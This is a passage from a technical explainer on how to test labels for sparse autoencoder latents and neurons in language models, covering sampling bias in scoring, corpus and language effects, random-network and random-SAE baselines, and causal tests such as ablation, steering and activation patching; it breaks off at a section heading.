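The test hides the low precision because it leaves out the 900 weaker activations, which include 675 of the 680 that don't fit the label. It hides the low recall because a random inactive token almost never concerns a bridge. With the same latent and the same label, other tests give very different scores:

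| Active tokens in the test | Inactive tokens in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | Random | 97.4% |
| Random sample of all 1,000 | Random | 65.9% |
| The 100 strongest | Only tokens about bridges | 47.5% |

A judge that guessed would get 50%. The last row is an extreme case, since nobody would build a test entirely from the latent's misses, but including even a few such tokens would reveal a problem that random tokens don't.

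Sampling the full range also affects which label the model writes. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided each latent's activating passages into four groups by strength and took five from each. If bridges are equally common throughout the weaker 900 activations, only six or seven of the 20 passages would be about bridges. The labelling model would have to write a broader label that also fits the others, or report no pattern.

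*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a mixture of up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. Its tests include random passages on which the latent is inactive and, separately, harder ones on which another latent with a similar direction is active instead. The labelling model and the judge read different articles, so a label can't score well merely by describing the passages it came from.

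Plain accuracy over the whole corpus would be no better than the balanced test. The label "bridges" is wrong for 680 active and 1,680 inactive tokens, so it is 99.76% accurate. In a corpus without unicorns, the label "unicorns" would be wrong only for the 1,000 active tokens, so it would be 99.9% accurate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 measures on two GPT-2 models, using cases with known answers. Correlation ranked first for both models, while accuracy ranked 13th for one and 14th for the other. Correlation ranked only 15th on a mixture of the strongest and random examples, as in the steps above.

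The label "bridges" is still useful for this latent's strong activations. If we count only the 100 strongest, precision is 95% and recall is just under 5%. A reader who sees a strong activation can therefore be fairly confident that the text concerns a bridge, but would need a different latent, or several, to find every passage about bridges.

### Scoring well without reading the label

A test can also be too easy because the passages give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random latents of GPT-2 Small. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the software had cut the passage so that the token with the highest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, and simply counting the marks reached 96.9%.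 The language models that had served as judges reached 83.8%.

OpenAI's original tests had a similar weakness, because they listed each neuron's strongest passages first. Predicting activity on the first five passages and none on the others gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence for a label, since a judge could use such cues to get one with any label. This doesn't show that the judges relied on the cues, and they would have scored higher if they had fully exploited them. Comparisons between two labels for the same latent may be safer, because both benefit from the same cue. One judge scored higher on the stored extracts than on natural stretches of text, but the researchers found no clear evidence that this changed which labels scored higher than others.

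### The same neuron in different corpora

Even a sample from the full range covers only the corpus it comes from. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how much this matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of the language model Google released in 2018. They gave BERT a large set of sentences, chose a neuron in its last layer and read the sentences that activated that neuron most strongly.

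The researchers first tested neuron 221 on 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora. The sentences that activated it most strongly seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. They then ran the same neuron on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, where it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. With a collection of books, they found a third interpretation. The model was the same each time, and the strongest examples in each corpus had a clear pattern.

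A later survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. It explains that sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and that the most extreme sentences in a region tend to resemble one another. They may therefore share a pattern that reflects the region more than the neuron. But the survey also reports that some directions in BERT had a consistent meaning across datasets.

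Latents may be less prone to this problem than neurons, because training pushes them to be inactive on most text, but the method doesn't rule it out. If the imaginary bridge latent were labelled using a corpus of cookery books, none of its activations would concern bridges. A labelling model would describe whatever those activations had in common, and a judge given the same books might well confirm the label.

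### How often labels are wrong

Jing Huang and colleagues measured the errors in GPT-4's early labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had a correlation score of at least 0.8. For each, they computed the $F_1$ score, which is low if either precision $P$ or recall $R$ is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

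For the bridge latent, $F_1$ is about 0.21. GPT-4's labels, which were some of the best-scoring available, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with neurons at random. If precision and recall were equal, an $F_1$ of 0.56 would mean that 44% of a neuron's activations did not fit its label and that the neuron did not activate on 44% of the cases that did.

A survey from the same year, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), nevertheless reports that high-scoring explanations account for most of the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The two findings are compatible because a few very strong activations can dominate a correlation, whereas $F_1$ counts weak and strong activations equally. Which measure is more relevant depends on whether weak activations matter for the purpose.

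More recent labels for latents also contain plain mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe latents of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with the labels on Neuronpedia. One latent activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained model described it as activating on phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

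Li and colleagues then examined 100 of the trained model's descriptions that a judge had given the lowest possible score for similarity to the stored label. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to stored labels that were ambiguous, noisy or wrong, 27% to the trained model, 18% to latents that are active too rarely to describe well, and 11% to the judge. The 43.5% is not an estimate of the share of poor labels in Neuronpedia, because the researchers looked only at extreme disagreements, where a bad stored label is much more likely than usual. But the analysis does show that a mismatch with a stored label is weak evidence against a new one.

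Rewriting a label does not help when the passages that activate a latent have no coherent pattern, because no label would be right. Three interpretability researchers used the system that Kim and colleagues built to sort all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher sorted between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest. For each researcher, about 43 to 46% of the latents ended up in the category for such incoherent cases, "noisy activation".

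These percentages are rough. The classifier's decisions agreed poorly with a reference set that one member of the team built with help from a language model, though the researchers' own decisions agreed with it much better. According to the same reference set, sorting the latents by their scores alone would have classified 58% of the noisy ones as well explained.

### Labels that are right until one compares them

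Kim and colleagues also report a problem that readers miss when they look at labels one at a time. One latent activated on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another activated only on "state" and was labeled "references to 'state'". Both latents had faithful labels, but when one of the researchers read their activating passages side by side, the first latent appeared to cover every word that starts with "sta" except "state".

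This looks like the absorption that others have found for words starting with a particular letter. It is one researcher's judgment about one pair, and the experts put at most 57 of the 16,384 latents in the category for such arbitrary divisions. But the category covers only pairs with similar directions, so it may leave out others. Anyone who used the label "words starting with 'sta'" to monitor a text would miss "state", one of the most common such words, whereas the label "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" is accurate, though clumsy.

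Many latents may even have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 latents in one set of annotations have the label "plural nouns". Each of these labels could pass a test against random text, and yet a reader could not tell from them what distinguishes one latent from another. The paper proposes a test, *discrimination scoring*, for this purpose:

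1. For each latent, find the other latents whose activations overlap most with its own.
2. For each of these rivals, collect pairs of texts, one for the latent and one for the rival.
3. Ask a judge how well the latent's label fits each text.
4. Compute the share of pairs in which the label fits the latent's own text better.

When "station" is paired with "state", the label "words starting with 'sta'" fits both words equally well and fails, while the version with the exception passes. The paper also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. The penalty seems too severe if the latents do respond to plural nouns, perhaps in different contexts. The label is then true of each latent but incomplete, and naming the context would be a better remedy.

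### The same meaning in other words

If a label names a meaning, the latent should stay active when that meaning is worded differently. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this by generating new texts similar to those that activate a latent and checking how often they activate it too. It identifies eight latents whose labels scored over 0.9 even though none of the new texts activated them. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the generated passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the latent. Other latents responded reliably to new texts and seemed easy to interpret, but their labels had low scores.

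*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses paraphrases to study TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token. In GPT-2, latents that were active on at least half of all tokens nearly always stayed active after the text was reworded. Latents active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens stayed active only 64.5% of the time with $k=32$, and 49.7% with $k=128$. The number of latents in the SAE made little difference.

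Keeping more latents active makes them less reliable, because with a larger $k$ the scores around the cutoff lie closer together and a small change in wording can push a latent below its neighbours. Latents just above the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A latent can therefore disappear after a paraphrase even when the model's activations have hardly changed.

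Some rare latents may also respond to a particular word or construction, in which case they should stop activating when the text no longer contains it. A label that names a meaning is then wrong, because the latent tracks specific wording.

### The same meaning in Serbian

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other by fixed rules without losing anything. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test whether labels hold across languages and alphabets. The material was 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A language model paraphrased them, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. The test had three steps:

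1. Run each sentence through Google's Gemma 3 27B, and record which latents are active on its last token.
2. Keep a latent for a given sentence if it is active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if its Neuronpedia label describes content rather than spelling or language.
3. Check whether the latent is also active on other versions of that sentence, and count a miss if it isn't.

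The table gives the miss rates for the earliest and the latest of the four layers that Karne tested:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English. For instance, a latent labelled "diseases and conditions" activated on a sentence about infectious diseases in one Serbian alphabet but not in the other. A reader could not tell this from the labels. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, so the problem was not specific to one labelling model.

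The factor of four exaggerates the contrast between languages. Karne selected latents that were active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which favours other versions in those two languages, so Karne treats the difference as an upper limit. The comparison between the Serbian alphabets is fairer because neither version was used to select latents. In layer 53, latents missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the two have the same words and meaning. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic, which fits the general order of the results but has not been tested.

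Karne also read 60 of the missed sentences and the labels of the latents that missed them. The labels fitted the latents' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label was therefore already inadequate in English, and a miss like this in Serbian is little evidence of whether the latent recognises emergency preparedness there.

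The misses therefore have at least two causes, and the published rates do not separate them. Counting only sentences that express the labelled concept could do so. It would also help to check for activity across the whole sentence, since a label like "mice" does not imply that the latent will be active on the last token. A miss need not mean that the model has lost the information, because a more general latent might be active instead in Serbian.

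### Evidence that labels track meaning

The same experiment gives good evidence that many latents do respond to meaning. Karne compared the sets of latents that were active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase, which shares neither its alphabet nor its wording. The number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either averaged 0.39 over all layers and reached 0.57 in the best layer, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

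If each sentence activated 20 latents, 0.39 would mean that two sentences shared about 11 of them, and 0.13 that they shared four or five. The general pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and in an SAE with 16 times as many latents. These results show that the latents capture some meaning for labels to describe, but not that the existing labels describe it.

Li and colleagues found more direct evidence by training models to describe a latent from only its direction and layer, without the passages that activate it. After training on other latents, Llama 3.1 8B described 1,550 new ones, and a judge gave its descriptions an average of 76 out of 100 for similarity to the stored labels. Copying the label of the most similar training latent scored 58.5.

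If stored labels mostly reflected accidents in the choice of passages, nobody could predict them from the direction alone. But the trained model could also have learned systematic errors, such as describing topics when the latent tracks phrasing. A separate test, which did not depend on agreement with the stored labels, measured how well a description predicts real activations. The new descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.45 and the stored labels 0.43. Both correlations are well above zero but leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

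The experts who used Kim and colleagues' system also ended up with 45 to 51% of latents in the "well explained" category. A label picked at random from a directory like Neuronpedia will therefore probably be informative about strong activations in familiar text. There is much less reason to trust it for weak activations, rare wordings or languages the labelling model did not read.

### Tests a label should pass

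1. **Full range.** Draw active tokens at random from all the latent's activations, and count how many fit the label. With 20 tokens, a true precision of 32% could easily come out anywhere between about 12% and 52%, so 100 or more are preferable. If only strong activations fit, give the threshold above which the label holds.
2. **Near misses.** Collect texts that fit the label and texts that almost fit it, without checking first whether the latent is active on them. For "bridges", these might include footbridges, viaducts, ferries, tunnels and dental bridges. If the latent is inactive on footbridges, recall is lower than the label suggests. If it is active on ferries and tunnels, "ways of crossing water" may be a better label.
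3. **Rewording.** Replace the words in activating passages while keeping their meaning, and then keep the words while changing their meaning. A latent for bridges should stay active on "the span across the river" and be inactive on "bridge the gap". If the results are the other way round, label the word and not the thing.
4. **Other languages.** Translate sentences in which the labelled property is clearly present, and compare the miss rates with those for paraphrases in the original language. If there are no translations to test, name the language of the corpus in the label's description.
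5. **Paired features.** Find the latents with the most similar directions and those whose activations overlap most, and read their passages next to each other. Where two latents divide a property between them, mention the division in both labels.

Researchers should write the results next to the label, since a single score cannot convey them. For the imaginary latent, an entry might read: "Bridges, when strongly active. Fits 95% of the 100 strongest activations and 32% of all activations. Active on 16% of tokens about bridges. Tested on English web text only." Someone hoping to use the latent to find passages about bridges would know from the third sentence to look for a different latent.

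## Comparing labels with those of random networks and random features

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, we should expect about 500 false positives.

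*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same complaint about research on neural networks. In one demonstration, a copy of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, although it had learned nothing about language. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but it would not remove an effect that is well above chance and just as large in a random network as in a trained one.

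The paper proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Someone who publishes a label should compare it with a *null hypothesis* by running the whole labelling procedure on a system that contains nothing like what the label describes. If latents from that system also score about 0.9, a score of 0.9 is no evidence for the label. She should also report how much the score varies. And she should report which other explanations fit equally well, because beating a null hypothesis rules out only that hypothesis. For example, the latent that activates on both "coffee" and "coffin" might easily beat a random latent under the label "references to coffee", even though the label is wrong.

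### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
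- the same, but with the trained *embeddings*, the vectors from which the model starts for each token
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs

They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and act as the judge in a fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the three random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that labelling scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer, so the problem does not arise in every network.

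The low scores of the control suggest where the patterns come from. A random network still starts from the same vector each time the word "bridge" occurs, and it processes that vector by fixed rules. Suppose a vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions, so that $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

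$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so an SAE may still find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found the outputs fairly easy to describe with few latents, even when the inputs were unstructured noise. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve structure in the text or add some of their own.

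They also measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the *entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that activates only on "bridge" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from earlier to later layers. In random models, entropy generally stayed lower, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

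The label "the word *bridge*" could accurately describe what such a latent responds to. The claim that the latent represents the word would still be false, because a random network has no working predictions to which the latent could contribute. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and their entropy measure showed a difference that the labelling scores did not. But high entropy is not enough to show that a latent represents something either, since the latents in the noise control also had high entropy.

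### SAEs with random parts

Even if a model has learned a great deal, the SAE that analyses it may have learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their three baselines restrict either the latents' directions or the encoder weights, which determine when latents activate:

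- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the directions and the threshold above which each latent activates.

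The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tests. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents per SAE and used the labels to tell 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. The best baseline was right 87% of the time, and the trained SAE 90%.

The second test, *sparse probing*, picks the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new reviews. The best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

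In the third test, *causal editing*, the researchers copied some of the latent activations for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The model should then give Japan as Paris's country but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The best baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

These headline figures don't all come from the same baseline. The following results are for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds:

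| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder's 0.55 for editing is only slightly above the 0.5 that an edit would score if it changed nothing, since it would average 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others.

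The soft-frozen decoder does best at editing, but its directions are less random than the name suggests. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{m}$ a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{m},$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{m}$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. Editing then fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so some of the baseline's success does survive with much less room to learn.

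The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for judging labels, because a label describes when a latent activates and the other two baselines can learn that freely. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the test can detect whether an SAE has learned when its latents should activate. But 30% is still a large share for latents with random encoder weights. Their inputs are the activations of a trained model, so some of them will match meaningful patterns by chance. One of the baselines' best latents was labeled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

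Chance also contributes to the results of sparse probing, much as it did with the salmon. The test chooses the best of 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a concept by chance.

Trained latents could still be meaningful. An eye test with only one huge letter would give the same result for people with good and poor sight, which would be a reason to change the test. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They also found that, across two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than a baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing, although each comparison used only three seeds.

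Their more direct evidence against SAEs comes from artificial data, where they knew the 3,200 true directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE found only 7 to 9% of them, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth type found 43%. All four mostly found the common directions, which is a reason to be more careful with labels for latents that rarely activate. However, the directions in this data were active independently of each other, which is unlikely in a language model.

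### Tests that separate trained from untrained SAEs

If trained latents do carry more meaning than random ones, a better test should show it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs for image models on photographs in which people had marked objects or the attributes of birds. Its first score finds up to three latents whose activity best matches each annotation and computes $F_1$ for the match. Its second uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checks whether the matching latents switch on or off as they should.

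Both scores were much lower for an untrained SAE, and the second fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were less reliable. One hardly distinguished trained from untrained SAEs, another distinguished them for everyday scenes but not for birds, and a third was higher for the untrained SAE.

This is good evidence that training the SAE makes its latents correspond more closely to properties people recognise. However, the untrained SAE was entirely random, so it is easier to beat than baselines that train half of the SAE. The image models were all trained, so the experiment doesn't test what an SAE would find in a random image model.

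The two scores can also diverge as SAEs get larger. For one type of SAE tested on birds, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited images peaked early and then got much worse. Because larger SAEs also match more annotations by chance, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Labelling scores could use the same simple correction.

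### How large a difference has to be

A small difference from a baseline means little if the same test gives different results each time. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for evaluating SAEs, five times on one unchanged SAE. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs differ reliably, at the 95% level, only if the difference exceeds

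$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For interpretability, $s$ was 0.004, so the difference has to be about 0.016. For sparse probing with one latent it has to be 0.035.

If that first threshold carries over to Korznikov and colleagues' slightly different test, their gap of 0.03 in interpretability is small but probably real. Their other gaps are less certain. For probing, the gap was 0.03 and the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds. For editing, the gap was 0.01 and the standard deviation was 0.049. These results are better evidence that the tests could not distinguish the trained SAE from its baseline than that the two are equally good.

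Besides being noisy, some tests can rank a worse SAE above a better one. One SAEBench test measures how well removing latents reduces a classifier's bias, such as assuming that doctors are men. On artificial data, Chanin found that a perfect SAE scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Scores on another test fell as SAEs received more training. Sparse probing did better, because SAEs that had recovered more of the true directions tended to score higher. Its most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin could not check the interpretability test this way because it needs real text, which the artificial data lacked.

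### Which baseline to run

The right baseline depends on what the label's author wants to claim:

| Claim | Baseline | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits this latent in particular | The same label, tested on other latents of the SAE | The label is too general, or the test too easy |
| Training the SAE found this pattern | A frozen-encoder SAE on the same model | Random encoder weights would have done as well |
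| The model learned this pattern | An SAE on a copy of the model with random weights | The pattern comes from the text or the network's design |
| The model's later layers add something to its embeddings | Random weights, but trained embeddings | The embeddings already contain the pattern |

1. Use the same text, SAE size, number of active latents, labelling model and judge for the baseline as for the real SAE. Choose the test passages in the same way, because an easier test would raise the score of either one.
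2. Compare each label with the whole range of baseline scores as well as the average. If $m$ of $B$ random latents score at least as high as the label in question, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random latents, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, which may be enough for one label chosen in advance. But in an SAE with 16,384 latents, about 819 would pass at the 5% level even if none were better than random, so it is more useful to compare the shares of trained and random latents that reach a given score. If 60% of the trained latents and 15% of the random ones score at least 0.90, up to a quarter of the labels that pass may be no better than random, since 15 is a quarter of 60. The comparison should be repeated with several seeds, both for training the SAE and for running the test, and the spread reported. If the difference between trained and random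 latents is smaller than the spread, the report should say that the test could not separate the two. The result should appear next to the label and name the baseline, for example: "Score 0.90. Of 200 latents from a frozen-encoder SAE on the same layer, 30 scored as high." The p-value in this example is about 0.15, so the score alone is weak evidence that training the SAE found the pattern.

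## Testing whether the network uses a feature as its label says

Even a label that clearly beats its random baseline supports only the response claim, because the network may not use the feature. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as a violent word in the prompt, that affects these later activations and also leads to the refusal by another route. A researcher could then predict the refusal from the later layer, although changing that layer would not affect the refusal. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens.

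### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea imagines a person whose neurons differ slightly in colour, in a way that happens to match relations between things around her. The colours don't represent those things, because nothing in her brain responds to a neuron's colour. For Shea, a correspondence between internal states and the world gives those states content only if the system uses the correspondence to perform a task.

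Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this requirement to language models and divides it into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing depends on the internal relations that match something in the world.
- **Success relevance.** How well the system performs its task depends on how good the match is.

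The distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered "Warsaw" instead of "Poland" because one step in its processing added a particular vector. When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it tended towards "Beijing". But in 37% of cases, adding the vector had no effect.

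Success relevance is harder to establish because language reflects the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. This arrangement might help a model because it matches the colours, or only because it matches how people use the words. Williams suggests telling such explanations apart with cases where word use doesn't match the world. For example, texts may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could shift a model's activations towards the real pairs of countries and capitals, then towards the pairs that are most common in text, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

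The answer depends on what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict the most likely next word but get the capital wrong. Williams argues that training determines which standard applies. A model trained only to predict text has just that task, but training that rewards answers people rate as honest and helpful can also give a model the task of getting facts right.

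In 2023 Chen and colleagues came close to carrying out Williams's test. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two models and shifted the activations for each city away from its true coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival correspondence with patterns in text. They also scored the answers on geographic accuracy, although both models had learned only to predict text. The experiment therefore shows that the models are sensitive to these directions, but not that they use them to represent places.

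### Removing a feature

*Ablation* means setting a feature to zero or subtracting its contribution from the model's activations. If the model then gets worse at the cases the label covers, the feature normally contributes to the model's performance on them.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, made ablation part of a five-stage procedure: state in advance what would count as success, find candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features would work as monitors. Munigety applied it to GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each of 16 names, a small SAE had at least one latent that was strongly active when that name was the answer and hardly active when it was the repeated name.

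"Mary is the recipient" would therefore be an excellent label if judged as a response claim. Munigety measured the difference between the scores (*logits*) that the model gave the right and wrong names, which normally averaged about 3.7. Subtracting one latent reduced this difference by an average of 0.67 when the latent's own name was the answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. The latents therefore contribute to the answer, but the model still chose the right name 98% of the time after Munigety removed 15 of them at once.

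Ablation can make a feature look unused when other parts of the network carry the same information. It can also make a feature look more important than it is, because the altered activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, or because the feature's direction also carries something the label leaves out. A useful control is to remove other features that are equally active and check that this does less damage. If removing a latent for "Mary" has no effect on sentences with other names, that is weaker evidence, because the latent is presumably almost inactive on those sentences and there is little to subtract.

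The most selective latents did not have the largest effects when removed. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, but removing it reduced the difference by 0.34. The latent for "Tom" had a ratio of about 10, and removing it reduced the difference by 1.01. Across ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. This gives no reason to treat selectivity as a sign of importance. It also doesn't show that selective latents matter less, because with so few latents a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

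Munigety then changed the sentences to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". The latents remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell to 0.42, from 0.89 with the original wording in the same round of tests. The label still correctly described when the latents activated, so they would still work as monitors, but it described their effects less accurately. Munigety thinks such partial effects are typical of language models, but one small model, one task and an SAE trained only on sentences of this kind aren't enough to establish that.

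### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, $m$ is often the feature's highest activation in ordinary text, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If the model starts writing about tennis when a researcher raises a "tennis" latent, the direction can produce talk of tennis in the tested conditions, but the model may not use the direction for that purpose in normal operation.

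Steering at extreme strengths is especially misleading. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-8)$, where $y$ is the latent's contribution, and that $y$ never exceeds 5 in ordinary text. The neuron then outputs 0, so the latent has no effect through it. Steering at ten times the maximum raises $y$ to 50 and the neuron's output to 42, an effect the latent never has in ordinary text. Strong negative steering has the same problem. An SAE latent's activation is never below zero, so setting it to zero already removes its contribution, and pushing it far below zero can add effects that the latent never has.

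Researchers should steer with the feature at several strengths, including ones that occur in ordinary text, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

### Swapping activations between inputs

In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. The copied values occur in normal operation, which avoids the main problem with steering. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted its activations for the tower so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time, and restoring certain activations in the middle layers brought "Paris" back. Munigety found that copying the output of a single *attention head*, a component that moves information between tokens, completely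 switched GPT-2's preference from one name to the other.

A successful swap shows that the copied activations carry information that affects the output, but not what that information is. Copying activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum might transfer the city, the country, the language or the building's age. The two inputs should therefore differ only in the property the label describes.

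Meng and colleagues also edited the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". So even a successful edit may change less than we imply when we say "the model now believes the tower is in Rome".

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only what they have tested. If changing a layer alters how often a model refuses, researchers can report that effect for prompts like the ones they used. They would need more evidence to claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

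### The coffee latents in Llama 3.1

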